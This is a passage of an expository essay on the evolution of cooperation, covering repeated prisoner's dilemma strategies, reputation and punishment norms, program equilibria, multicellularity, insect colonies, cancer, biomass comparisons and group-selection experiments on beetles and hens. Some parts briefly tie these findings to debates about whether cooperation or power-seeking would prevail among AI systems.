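For repeated play to sustain cooperation, the players also mustn't know which round is the last. If they do, neither can lose anything later by defecting in that round, so both defect. Since nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change that, they have no reason to cooperate in that round either, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round.

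Mistakes are another problem. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, by which time the first is cooperating again. They then take turns defecting until another mistake interrupts the pattern. A strategy called win-stay, lose-shift recovers better. It repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and switches after a payoff of 0 or 1. When both players use it, an accidental defection leads to one round of mutual defection, after which both cooperate again. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), Nowak and Karl Sigmund reported that it succeeded in simulations with mutation and selection. But it returns to cooperating after every round of mutual defection, so a constant defector can exploit it every other round. In long games, it resists defectors only if *b* is more than twice *c*.

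### Reputation

People also help strangers they will probably never meet again. In Nowak's model of indirect reciprocity, cooperators help everyone except those they know to be defectors, and *q* is the probability of knowing another player's reputation. When two cooperators meet, each gains *b* − *c*. A defector gets help only from cooperators who don't know his reputation, so he expects *b*(1 − *q*). Rare defectors do worse if *q* > *c*/*b*, the same threshold as before. As with direct reciprocity, constant defection is also stable.

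This model leaves out how players judge someone who refuses to help. If observers looked only at the act, a cooperator who turned away a known defector would lose his good reputation. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) analyse norms that also take into account the recipient's reputation, and sometimes the helper's. They recover the "leading eight", a known set of norms that can keep a population cooperating almost all the time if errors are rare. Under all eight, people with a good reputation are expected to help others with a good reputation, and lose their own if they don't. They can refuse to help someone with a bad reputation without losing theirs, and that person can regain a good reputation by helping someone who has one.

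Glynatsi and colleagues calculate how much a good reputation is worth. Under the two simplest of the eight norms, it's worth exactly *b*, because it brings on average one extra act of help before the player next decides whether to help someone and earns a new reputation. A player therefore gains by helping someone with a good reputation if this raises the player's own chance of a good reputation by more than *c*/*b*. Errors reduce how much helping raises that chance. Without errors, the benefit only has to exceed the cost. If observers assign the wrong reputation 10% of the time, 10% of attempts to help fail, and 10% of refusals look like help, the benefit has to be at least 1.54 times the cost.

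These results assume that everyone knows everyone else's reputation and agrees on it. In real populations, gossip gives people different opinions of the same person. In 2006, Nowak wrote that nobody had yet exactly analyzed that situation using reputations with more levels than good and bad.

### Many equilibria, and ways out of each

A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching alone. According to the folk theorem, a repeated prisoner's dilemma that is likely enough to continue has infinitely many equilibria. Any division of the possible payoffs can arise in one of them, provided each player gets at least as much as from constant mutual defection. Repetition thus allows lasting cooperation, but also lasting defection and arrangements in which one side gains much more than the other.

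Evolutionary stability is a stricter standard. It requires that any rare alternative do worse than the strategy almost everyone already uses. Axelrod had argued that tit for tat meets a standard of this kind. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) replied, in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, that no pure strategy meets it. A pure strategy is one that never chooses its moves at random.

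*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) explains how cooperation breaks down. In a population of tit-for-tat players, someone who always cooperates does as well as everyone else, since nobody defects. Selection doesn't remove such players, so their number can grow by chance. If they become common enough, a player who always defects can exploit them and take over. With the values used above (*b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *w* = 0.9), this becomes possible once players who always cooperate exceed 63% of the population.

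Cooperation can return in a similar way. In a population of constant defectors, a player who defects first and then copies his partner's previous move also does as well as everyone else. If such players become common by chance, a strategy that opens with two rounds of cooperation can establish itself, because these players respond by cooperating.

García and van Veelen showed that paths of this kind lead out of every equilibrium. They also simulated populations of 512 and 1,024 players, in which mutation could make strategies arbitrarily complex. The populations repeatedly moved between defection and cooperation, so cooperation wasn't permanent, but it could still be common. More complex strategies can't prevent these cycles, because the theoretical result holds for strategies of any complexity. García and van Veelen argue that the level of cooperation depends more on which kinds of mutation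 arise than on how complex strategies are.

*Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows an important exception to Boyd and Lorberbaum's result. A pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if players always have some chance of making a mistake and the strategy is the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Mistakes reveal how players respond to defection, so a player who always cooperates no longer does as well as one who retaliates when he should, and selection can remove him. But constant defection also satisfies the condition, so mistakes don't favour cooperation in particular.

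### Extortion and generosity

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player can force a fixed relationship between the two players' average scores, whatever the other does. With Axelrod's payoffs, a player can ensure that his gain over the mutual-defection score of 1 is three times his opponent's. To do this, he cooperates with probability 11/13 after both cooperated, 1/2 after only the opponent defected, 7/26 after only he defected, and 0 after both defected.

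The opponent's best reply to this extortion is to always cooperate. The extortioner then averages 3.73 points per round and the opponent 1.91, whereas two players who always cooperate would get 3 each. An opponent who always defects gets 1.

Extortioners do badly when they meet each other. Each player's gain over 1 would have to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. A population of extortioners therefore earns as little as a population of defectors. García and van Veelen cite Hilbe and colleagues, who found that extortioners can help cooperation get started but are never a stable outcome of evolution. In *A Twist in Evolutionary Game Theory*, Yandell reports on another study in which a selfish strategy failed over time in an evolving population.

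Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied generous strategies, the opposite of extortionate ones. When two players fall short of full cooperation, a generous player accepts a larger loss than the opponent, for example three times as large. If both players follow this strategy, each one's loss must be three times the other's. This is possible only if both losses are zero, so both get 3, the payoff for full cooperation. Stewart and Plotkin found that generous strategies resist replacement in all but the smallest populations and can replace uncooperative ones. However, this resistance protects them only from invaders that selection favours. Equally successful strategies can still spread by chance and then allow defectors to invade, as in García and van Veelen's cycles.

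In a population of two, a player who beats his only opponent also beats the average, but in a large population, a player who does slightly worse than each of his opponents can still do better than most of the population. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, call strategies that achieve mutual cooperation "partners" and those that never let the opponent come out ahead "rivals". They checked every strategy in a large class and found some that are both. One of these did well in their evolutionary simulations under a wide range of conditions, so a cooperative player doesn't always have to tolerate being outscored.

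In all these models, strategies evolve but payoffs stay fixed. In *Collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (2014), Stewart and Plotkin let both evolve and assumed that larger benefits come with larger costs. Cooperation then often collapsed, and average payoffs could fall even as the potential reward for mutual cooperation rose.

The condition for tit for tat suggests that a population can lose cooperation by making it more productive. Suppose that the benefit rises from 3 to 6 and the cost from 1 to 3.5. Mutual cooperation now yields 2.5 per round instead of 2, but *c*/*b* has risen from 0.33 to 0.58. If the chance of another round is one half, it was above *c*/*b* before the change but is below it afterwards, so tit for tat no longer resists defectors.

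### Punishment can stabilise any norm

Reciprocity works less well in larger groups. In a public goods game, a player who stops contributing because one member cheated also hurts everyone who contributed, whereas punishment can target only the cheater.

In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1992) showed that punishment can sustain customs that benefit nobody, as well as cooperation. In a simple example, a group of ten has a custom that costs each member 3 units and benefits nobody. Anyone who breaks it pays a fine of 1 unit to each of the other nine, and collecting a fine costs the punisher more than it brings in. A member who breaks the custom saves 3 units and loses 9, so everyone does better by keeping it.

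Members could still follow the custom and leave the punishing to others. This is a second free-rider problem, since punishing leaves the punisher worse off while others benefit. Boyd and Richerson propose that the group also punishes those who fail to punish, which leaves them worse off than if they had punished. Once everyone complies, there are few violations to punish, so maintaining the threat is only a small burden.

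This calculation doesn't include the custom's benefit to the group. The same fines would support contributions to a common store, a ban on contributing, or a painful initiation rite. A norm can persist as long as breaking it leaves an individual worse off than following it, so its survival is no evidence that it helps the group.

Punishment is also hard to establish. If following a custom lowers a person's payoff by 3 units and each punisher can lower an offender's payoff by only 1, at least four people must punish before complying is the better choice. The first punisher therefore loses payoff without changing anyone's behaviour. Reputation can provide part of the missing incentive to punish. In Glynatsi and colleagues' model, punishing someone with a bad reputation can be the best choice if it improves the punisher's chance of a good reputation enough to make up for the lost payoff. But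 this works only in a population that already values reputation and approves of punishment.

### Competition between groups with different norms

If many norms are stable, different groups may settle on different ones, and competition between groups can determine which norms spread. This form of group selection avoids the difficulty Darwin noticed, because a member who follows the local norm does better than one who breaks it. The group's success therefore doesn't have to make up for any sacrifice by the members who follow the norm.

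Suppose that half of a population lives in groups whose norm lets members leave three offspring each, and the other half in groups whose norm lets them leave two. In both kinds of group, punishment keeps rule-breakers from doing better than the rest. If the groups can grow without limit, the better norm's share of the population rises from 50% to 60%, 69% and 77% over three generations, and eventually approaches 100%. In the earlier example with two isolated groups, the cooperators' gains didn't last because nothing held back the defectors inside each group.

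Migration also erodes differences between groups less than in Traulsen and Nowak's model, because newcomers who break an established norm get punished and have to conform or do worse than their neighbours. The differences can therefore last long enough for the groups to compete.

*Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) applied this idea to norms of reputation. Its model includes selection both within and between groups, and it produced a simple norm called stern-judging, under which people earn a good reputation by helping the good or refusing to help the bad, and a bad one by doing the opposite.

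Stern-judging is one of the leading eight, but Glynatsi and colleagues found that it isn't the most robust of them against errors. It withstands the same error rates as a milder norm that never blames anyone for helping someone with a bad reputation. Players who deviate from stern-judging lose more on average, which Glynatsi and colleagues suggest is one reason it succeeds in simulations. So the norm that wins a simulated competition isn't necessarily the one that is stable under the widest range of conditions.

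Selection between equilibria makes premise 4 much easier to satisfy, but premises 2 and 3 still have to hold. Some group must already have the better norm, groups must grow or replace others at different rates, and new groups must inherit the norm. The norm needs to be better only for the group that has it, so a norm requiring everyone to join raids on the neighbours could spread in the same way as one requiring everyone to share food.

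### Agents that can read each other's code

Reciprocity usually requires that players meet again or that others observe them, so that someone can reward cooperation later. Computer programs can cooperate without either condition if each can read the other's source code before it moves. Game theorists call a stable pair of such programs a program equilibrium.

The simplest cooperative program cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. This protects it from exploitation, but two versions with trivially different code will defect against each other. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call this program CliqueBot and develop two more flexible ones in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. PrudentBot also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always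 defects.

| Program | Against an exact copy | Against FairBot | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | cooperates | defects | defects | defects |
| FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| PrudentBot | cooperates | cooperates | defects | defects |

Each FairBot's move depends on what it can prove about the other, so it isn't obvious that two FairBots will cooperate. The proof that they do uses a theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 rather than simulation, which would never end because each program would have to simulate the other simulating it. Löb's theorem applies to any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S.

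If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" is provable, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and the statement is true. The proof system can prove this implication from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove the statement itself, so both FairBots find that proof and cooperate. The programs don't need identical code and can even be written in different programming languages.

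PrudentBot exploits programs that would cooperate with anyone. Barasz and colleagues defend this by comparing such a program to a cold virus, which could mutate and make its host much sicker but doesn't, yet few people would repay it by infecting their friends. PrudentBot's policy also prevents one of the ways cooperation collapses in repeated games. Unconditional cooperators can multiply by chance among FairBots, as they can among tit-for-tat players, until defectors take over. Selection removes them from a population of PrudentBots because PrudentBots exploit them.

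Code reading also helps cooperation get started. A lone tit-for-tat player loses something to every defector in the first round, but a lone FairBot doesn't, because it defects against defectors from the start. Two FairBots that meet do better than everyone else. This advantage assumes that reading code and searching for proofs requires no resources. Constant defection by both sides is still an equilibrium, since neither program can gain by changing alone.

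The proofs rest on three assumptions:

- each program receives the other's actual code, with no possibility of deception;
- the formal system never proves anything false about what the programs do;
- each program can search long enough to find the proof it needs.

A program that checks proofs only up to a fixed length can still cooperate if the limit is high enough, but the search could take impractically long. Barasz and colleagues conclude that their results do not yet mean that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a single encounter. They also show that no program does best against every opponent, because an opponent can single out one program for punishment and cooperate with all the others. They leave open how three or more programs would agree on dividing a prize.

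## Evidence from multicellular organisms and insect colonies

People who expect cooperation to win often point to the human body. They argue that if selfish units always outcompeted cooperative ones, early multicellular organisms would have reverted to single cells, because cells that put their own multiplication first would have left more descendants than their neighbours. But plants and animals exist, so selfish units can't always win.

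That is good evidence that defectors don't always win, but it doesn't show that cooperators usually do, because it leaves out the groups of cells that fell apart and the lineages that never formed lasting groups. Some multicellular lineages, such as the fungal lineage that led to baker's yeast, became single-celled again. To learn anything about premise 4, we need to know what the lasting groups had that the others lacked.

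Biologists call the origin of multicellular bodies a major transition, an evolutionary change after which units that once reproduced alone reproduce only as parts of a larger unit. *Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity* (Fisher, Cornwallis and West, 2013) puts the number of major transitions at about eight. Genes joined into genomes, cells into organisms, and some insects into colonies.

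### What holds a body together

Most animals and plants begin life as a single cell, such as a fertilised egg, so all the cells of the body are genetically identical apart from new mutations. Relatedness between them is 1, and Hamilton's rule reduces to *b* > *c*. A liver cell that never leaves descendants can still spread its genes by helping the copies in the eggs or sperm.

Starting from one cell also limits what a mutant can gain. In the earlier example with two groups, a cooperator leaves 5*p* offspring and a defector 1 + 5*p*, where *p* is the share of cooperators. Suppose one cell in a body of ten mutates into a defector. It leaves 5.5 offspring while each of the nine cooperators leaves 4.5, so defectors rise from 10% to 12% of the cells. Each of these offspring then founds a new body and multiplies to ten cells before the next round. Every cell leaves 5 offspring in a body that grew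 from a cooperator, but only 1 in a body that grew from a defector, because there are no cooperators to exploit. Defectors then make up less than 3% of the next generation.

Early in development, many animal embryos also set aside the cells that will become eggs or sperm. However fast a mutant skin cell multiplies, it can't pass the mutation on to the animal's young. An early germ line isn't essential, though. Most plants grow their flowers from the same shoot tips that produce stems and leaves, so a mutation in a shoot can end up in the seeds.

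Bodies also restrain cells that start to multiply when they shouldn't. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes several overlapping controls on cell division, some of which make such a cell kill itself or stop dividing permanently.

Cells in most bodies have lost the ability to live alone. A cell that specialises in carrying oxygen or conducting signals can't feed itself outside the body. This dependence makes the transition to multicellular life hard to reverse, but it can't explain how the transition began, since the first cells to form groups could still live alone.

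### Staying together and coming together

Fisher and colleagues tested the effect of relatedness by comparing two ways of forming a group. In 149 of their 168 species, new cells stay attached to their parent, so the whole group is a clone. In the other 19, separate cells come together and may differ genetically. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* forms groups this second way. Its cells can live alone for many generations and gather into a fruiting body only when conditions are harsh.

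Species that share a multicellular ancestor aren't independent evidence, so the number of separate lineages matters more than the number of species. Of the 12 lineages with clonal groups, nine evolved obligate multicellularity, in which the organism can't complete its life cycle as single cells. None of the five lineages with non-clonal groups did. If the nine were drawn at random from all 17 lineages, the chance that all of them would be clonal is about 1 in 110.

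Clonal species also had about six times as many types of cell and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells, which do not reproduce. Their groups contained roughly 100 times as many cells on average, and sterile cells, where they existed, made up about three times as large a share of the group. However, these last two differences weren't statistically significant, because the species varied widely and there were few independent origins to compare.

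Growing from one cell may also help because cells with a shared developmental history are easier to coordinate. Fisher and colleagues reply that coordination explains how cells can specialise but not why selection favours specialisation. That is a fair distinction, but almost every clonal species in the sample also starts from a single cell, so the comparison can't show how much relatedness would achieve without easier coordination.

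The environment may also influence how groups form. Fisher, Shik and Boomsma (2020), in *The evolution of multicellular complexity*, studied 139 species to test an older hypothesis that cells more often come together on land and stay together after dividing in water. Ros-Rocher, Reyes-Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Clonal-aggregative multicellularity tuned by salinity in a choanoflagellate*, report on a microbe that combines both routes and belongs to the group of closest living relatives of animals.

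Relatedness can't explain every major transition. The ancestors of mitochondria, which supply energy to our cells, were bacteria that came to live inside an unrelated host cell. The partners' interests overlap because they reproduce together, so a mitochondrion that ruins its host usually ruins its own chance of being passed on. Some writers speculate that people and AI systems could form a similar composite.

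### Monogamy and the first insect colonies

Insect colonies pose the same problem among whole animals instead of cells, since each worker could in principle breed. Helping evolves most easily in families of full siblings, whose mother mates with only one male, as defenders of kin selection argued against Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson. Boomsma (2009) concludes in *Lifetime monogamy and the evolution of eusociality* that permanently sterile castes have arisen only where parents mated for life.

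If the mother mates with two males instead, half of the young are only half-siblings. The helper's average relatedness to them falls from 1/2 to 3/8, so she has to raise at least four siblings for every three offspring she gives up. With very many fathers, she has to raise two siblings for each offspring.

Hughes and colleagues (2008), in *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality*, collected data on how often females mate in 267 species of ants, bees and wasps that live in such colonies. The species came from eight lineages in which colony life had evolved independently. The researchers used an evolutionary tree of these species to infer the mating habits of the earliest colonial females in each lineage. In all eight lineages, those females most likely each mated with a single male.

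E. O. Wilson disagreed that relatedness was the cause. According to Scientific American, he thought that insects cooperate because each gains from group life, and that they end up among relatives because they stay in the group. Hughes and colleagues consider their results incompatible with this view. But every species in their sample lives in colonies, so the eight origins alone don't show that monogamy made colonies more likely to evolve. If 90% of solitary ancestors also mated only once, all eight origins would be monogamous by chance 43% of the time. If only half did, this would happen about once in 256 cases. Hughes and colleagues also couldn't determine whether single mating came before colony life or evolved along with it.

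The second test compares when multiple mating evolved with when workers lost the ability to mate, so it doesn't depend on what solitary insects did. In some species, workers can no longer mate, so they can't found colonies or replace the queen. Kin selection theory predicts that multiple mating will usually evolve only after this loss, because by then workers can't respond to lower relatedness by leaving to breed. The data fit this prediction. No species whose females had more than two effective mates had workers that could still become queens, and in the lineages where some workers had lost the ability to mate, they lost it before multiple mating evolved or at about the same time.

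Wilson and Nowak (2014), in *Natural selection drives the evolution of ant life cycles*, also treat monogamy as common when colony life evolved, but explain it differently. The dispute is therefore less about the pattern than about whether close kinship made helping worthwhile or merely accompanied it. The order in which the traits evolved favours the first view, though comparable data on solitary species would make this evidence more convincing.

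### Why workers police each other

Honeybee queens mate with many males, which makes their workers less closely related, yet their colonies are still among the most cooperative societies known. Close relatedness therefore seems to matter more for starting this kind of cooperation than for maintaining it, and policing helps explain why.

In ants, bees and wasps, males develop from unfertilised eggs, so a worker who has never mated can still have sons. She is more closely related to a son (1/2) than to one of the queen's sons (1/4). This gives each worker an incentive to lay eggs, but the other workers may not benefit if she does.

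How closely a worker is related to another worker's son depends on how many fathers the colony has. If the two workers are full sisters, the relatedness is 3/8, and if they are half-sisters, it is 1/8. With *n* fathers contributing equally, the average is

1/8 + 1/(4*n*)

If all the workers in a colony have the same father, a worker's relatedness to her sisters' sons is 3/8, so she should prefer them to the queen's sons, to whom her relatedness is 1/4. With two fathers, her average relatedness to her sisters' sons is also 1/4. With ten fathers, it is only 0.15, so workers gain by destroying each other's eggs and leaving the queen's alone, even though each would do better still if her own eggs survived.

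In 1989, Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher reported that honeybee workers remove eggs laid by other workers. In other species, workers attack nestmates whose ovaries have begun to develop.

Policing can also evolve if egg-laying workers reduce the output of the whole colony, for example by working less. In a colony with one father, a worker's relatedness is 3/8 to another worker's son and 1/4 to a queen's son. Selection therefore favours removing a worker's son if the colony can raise more than 1.5 of the queen's sons in his place, since 1.5 × 1/4 = 3/8. The presence of policing doesn't by itself show whether it was favoured by relatedness or efficiency.

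Either way, policing reduces what a defector can gain, which makes premise 4 easier to satisfy. Policing doesn't require workers to make a sacrifice for the colony, because a honeybee worker that eats another worker's egg makes room for a closer relative.

### Cancer as defection within the body

These controls fail in cancer. Aktipis and colleagues list five kinds of cooperation that multicellular life relies on, and each breaks down in cancer.

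| What cells in a healthy body do | What cancer cells do |
|---|---|
| Limit their own division | Multiply without control |
| Die when they are damaged or no longer needed | Survive when they should die |
| Specialise in different tasks | Lose their specialised form and function |
| Share oxygen and nutrients | Take more than their share, for example by making new blood vessels grow towards them |
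| Maintain the material around them | Break it down and invade other tissue |

Aktipis and colleagues looked for cancer and similar growths in every branch of complex multicellular life, including plants, fungi and algae. They found breakdowns in cell specialisation in all of them, whereas invasive cancer is mainly known from animals. A cancer cell "cheats" only in the sense that it escapes the body's controls and multiplies faster as a result, not in the sense that it has a strategy.

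Whales and elephants get less cancer than expected for animals with so many cells that can mutate and so much time for mutations to occur, a puzzle known as Peto's paradox. A plausible explanation is that selection for large bodies also favoured stronger defences against cancer. If so, the amount of policing a group needs depends on its size, and policing can evolve as size does.

Cancer cells can also cooperate. According to *Principles of cooperation across systems*, selection between clusters of cancer cells may favour those whose cells benefit the whole cluster by releasing growth factors or signals that attract blood vessels. Some cells may also limit their own division and support others that keep dividing. Such a tumour would be a cooperative group in the sense of this argument, but its success would kill the body, which is a larger cooperative group.

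Most cancers die with their host. Selection within the body favours defecting cells, and a tumour may spend years outcompeting healthy cells. But its cells don't get into the eggs or sperm, so the next generation starts again from a single healthy cell.

A few cancers have escaped this limit by spreading to new hosts as living cells. Dogs pass on one such tumour when they mate, and Tasmanian devils pass on facial tumours when they bite each other. The dog tumour began in a single animal thousands of years ago and still survives. Its cells descend from a multicellular animal but now live as parasites, which is close to the return to single-celled life that supposedly never happened.

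Aktipis and colleagues also describe a leukaemia-like cancer that can affect up to 95% of the soft-shell clams in some populations in autumn. In 2015, Michael Metzger and colleagues reported genetic evidence that this cancer spreads from clam to clam.

Transmissible cancers are rare because the cells need a route into another body and have to survive its immune system. A body can tolerate some defecting cells as long as they can't spread to other bodies. Transmissible cancers illustrate the effect of migration in Traulsen and Nowak's model, where cooperation becomes harder to maintain if defectors can move to new groups.

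### Do cooperators dominate the living world?

Some writers on AI use biology to question the idea that planning, power-seeking agents will outcompete everyone else. They observe that people, ants and termites account for an unusually large share of animal biomass, and that all three stand out for cooperating with many others of their own species. Ants and termites hardly plan at all. These writers argue that evolution has rewarded cooperation more than power-seeking, and may do so again among AI systems.

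The figures for insects mostly support the claim. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) combines about 7,000 measurements from around 500 sites and estimates that arthropods in soil and leaf litter have a dry mass of about 200 million tons. Termites make up about 40% of that mass and ants about 10%. Since insects as a whole make up about two-thirds, ants and termites account for most of the insect mass in the soil. *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues, 2022) estimates that there are 20 quadrillion ants, which together outweigh all wild birds and mammals.

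The data are much poorer above ground. Rosenberg and colleagues' best estimate for arthropods there is about 50 million tons, but the true figure could be 200 million or more. Ants and termites would still make up most of the world's insect mass at the lower figure, but might not at the higher one. Their share also depends on climate. *Social Insects Dominate Eastern US Temperate Hardwood Forest Macroinvertebrate Communities* reports more than ten times as much ant mass as other invertebrate mass at a site in Florida, but no termites at one in Connecticut.

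Ants, termites and people together make up only roughly 6% of animal biomass and 0.02% of all biomass. Ants and termites combined contain about 0.06 gigatons of carbon, and people contain about the same. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo's 2018 census of the Earth's biomass gives the usual totals of 550 gigatons of carbon for all life, about 450 for plants, and 2 for all animals including people. *The Woody Planet* repeats these totals.

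| Group | Approximate biomass, in gigatons of carbon |
|---|---|
| All life | 550 |
| Plants | 450 |
| All animals | 2 |
| People | 0.06 |
| Ants and termites | 0.06 |

The biomass argument leaves out plants, fungi and bacteria on the grounds that they are too slow, or too small and simple, to control matter as animals do. The argument depends mostly on this exclusion. According to *The sizes of life*, biomass is concentrated in the smallest organisms, mainly bacteria and their relatives, and in the largest, mainly plants. An ant weighs about a milligram, which is between these two size ranges, where there is relatively little biomass.

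Adjusting for speed doesn't clearly favour ants and people either. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* multiplies the mass of organisms by the distance they travel. Human movement comes to about 4,000 gigaton-kilometres a year, more than that of all land animals, while bacterial movement comes to less than 50. But the total for all life is about 40,000, so most of the movement must take place in the sea. Marine arthropods, mostly crustaceans, also have about ten times the mass of land arthropods, and hardly any live in colonies with workers.

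Cooperators make up nearly all living biomass or almost none of it, depending on what counts as a cooperator. Counting trees, since each is a huge group of cooperating cells, would support the argument, because plants alone would then give cooperators more than 80% of all biomass. However, much of that biomass is dead wood. *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life* treats 90% of plant carbon as non-living wood, which would leave about 45 gigatons of carbon in living plant matter, against about 100 for everything else. Even bacteria cooperate, by releasing enzymes that also feed their neighbours.

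Biomass is also a poor test of premise 2. Bacteria have lived alongside multicellular organisms for more than a billion years and are still extremely abundant. Cooperative groups of cells evolved new ways of living but did not displace single-celled organisms from existing ones.

A better test is to compare cooperative species with similar species that cooperate less. West and colleagues review several such comparisons. Birds that breed cooperatively, with helpers at the nest, were twice as likely as other birds to move into harsh environments over the course of evolution, but living in a harsh environment didn't make cooperative breeding more likely to evolve. Among plant-eating insects, families that depend on bacterial partners have 15 times as many species as families without them. In an experiment with burying beetles, larger cooperative groups could breed across a wider range of temperatures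 because they were better at keeping flies away.

These results are evidence that cooperation can help a species spread, which is part of premise 1. But they come from only a few cases, and West and colleagues say biologists still lack both the data and a general theory of how cooperation affects species in the long run. Cooperation can also make a species vulnerable. Bacteria often lose the genes for products that benefit their neighbours, and this may reduce the range of environments in which they can live.

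### The transitions that nobody sees

All of this evidence comes from groups that lasted. A group of cells that broke up two billion years ago left no living descendants to compare with modern animals, and probably no fossils. We can therefore use the evidence to learn what successful groups have in common, but not to estimate how often groups succeed.

Kristian Rönn, who has written a book on evolutionary traps, makes a more radical version of this objection in *The Fragility of Life Hypothesis and the Evolution of Cooperation*. He argues that evolution may tend to destroy life, and that we don't notice because observers exist only where it hasn't done so yet. He asks us to imagine 10 billion sealed rooms, each with its own ecosystem. In each generation, each room has a one-in-six chance of producing a mutation that exhausts all its resources. After 126 generations, only about one room still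 contains life. Its inhabitants see that life has always survived there and conclude that it is robust, although their chance of dying out in the next generation is still one in six.

Rönn gives real examples of evolutionary suicide, in which selection favours a trait that destroys the population. When the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* runs short of food, its cells form colonies, and free riders that evolve there can drive the colonies extinct. He also cites the rise of oxygen about 2.4 billion years ago, when bacteria that had evolved photosynthesis poisoned many other organisms. Neither event ended life on Earth, but if one had, nobody would be here to record it.

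Rönn himself offers an argument against the hypothesis. If life is diverse enough, a single destructive mutant is unlikely to kill every kind of organism, and the survivors can recover. His rooms lack this diversity, since one bad mutation ruins everything in them. He doesn't claim to know whether the hypothesis is true, and thinks simulations or the discovery of life elsewhere would be better evidence than Earth's history.

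Another reply is that multicellularity and insect colonies have each evolved many times. Multicellularity has evolved more than 50 times, according to *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles*, and biologists have selected for simple multicellular clusters of yeast in the laboratory. Complex multicellularity has arisen at least seven times by Aktipis and colleagues' count, or five by Fisher and colleagues'. Human observers couldn't exist unless it had arisen in the ancestors of animals, and perhaps in plants, but they could exist without brown algae or the nine independent origins of colonies in ants, bees and wasps. The need for observers can't explain these cases, so they suggest that groups of close relatives become integrated fairly readily under conditions like those on Earth. But they don't show how many attempts failed, and they all happened on a planet where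 life survived.

The objection has more force for steps that happened only once. In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter noted that people appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected lifetime of some 10 billion years. If intelligent life usually evolved much faster than that, we would expect to live on a much younger planet. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, so that most planets never produce observers and the few that do produce them late. On this view, our history contains one or more "hard steps", each very unlikely to occur in the time available. Later writers have suggested that the origin of cells with nuclei and the origin of animals may have been hard steps.

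Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps. Complex cells and animals may have evolved without extraordinary luck once the environment could support them. A step may also look unique because other lineages that took it have died out. Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative to Carter's model and don't claim to have refuted it.

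Neither explanation changes the comparison between clonal and non-clonal groups, because both kinds evolved on Earth and some of each survive. Luck matters when we use the fact that cooperation overcame defection in our own ancestors to predict that it will do so elsewhere.

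## Selection experiments on animals, yeast and bacteria

In an experiment, researchers can count the groups that fail as well as those that last, which nobody can do for the history of life. By letting only some groups leave successors, they can also test directly whether groups pass on their traits (premise 3) and whether selection between groups can outweigh selection within them (premise 4).

### Flour beetles

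*Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (Wade, 1976) describes one of the first such experiments. Wade kept colonies of flour beetles and chose between them every 37 days. In one treatment, he founded new colonies from those with the most adults, and in another from those with the fewest. In a control treatment, he didn't choose between colonies, to see what selection within them would do by itself.

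*The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) reports that after nine rounds of selection, or about eleven months, colonies selected for large size averaged 178 adults and those selected for small size averaged 20. Over the same period, the control colonies shrank from more than 200 adults to about 50. Selecting the largest colonies therefore prevented most of the decline seen in the controls, but it didn't make the colonies larger than the original ones.

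Flour beetles eat one another's eggs, which gives the cannibal an extra meal but keeps the colony small. Goldsby and colleagues note that cannibalism was less common in the lines Wade selected for large colonies and more common in those selected for small ones. By selecting for large colonies, Wade had in effect selected for restraint, which benefits the colony although the individual beetle eats less.

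*The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, a review of livestock breeding, reports that Wade's selection between groups of beetles both increased and decreased colony size, even though he had formed the groups at random, whereas selection on individuals was ineffective. Individual selection probably failed because a beetle's own performance doesn't show how many of its neighbours' eggs it has eaten, while colony size does.

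### Caged hens

Hens in shared cages peck and sometimes kill each other, and farmers trim their beaks to limit the injuries. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, describes an experiment that began in 1982 with White Leghorn hens. He housed hens with the same father together, nine to a cage, and either bred from the whole group or rejected it. For comparison, he kept an unselected line in single-hen cages.

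| Annual figures for the selected line | At first | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Total egg mass per hen | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

Mortality fell to this level between the second and sixth generations, with most of the drop by the third. By the sixth, selected hens in shared cages died about as often as unselected hens kept alone, 9.1% of which died. Muir concluded that farmers might no longer need to trim the beaks of such hens.

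Longer survival accounts for roughly 90 of the 146 additional eggs, because a hen that survived 348 days at the original laying rate would have laid about 181.

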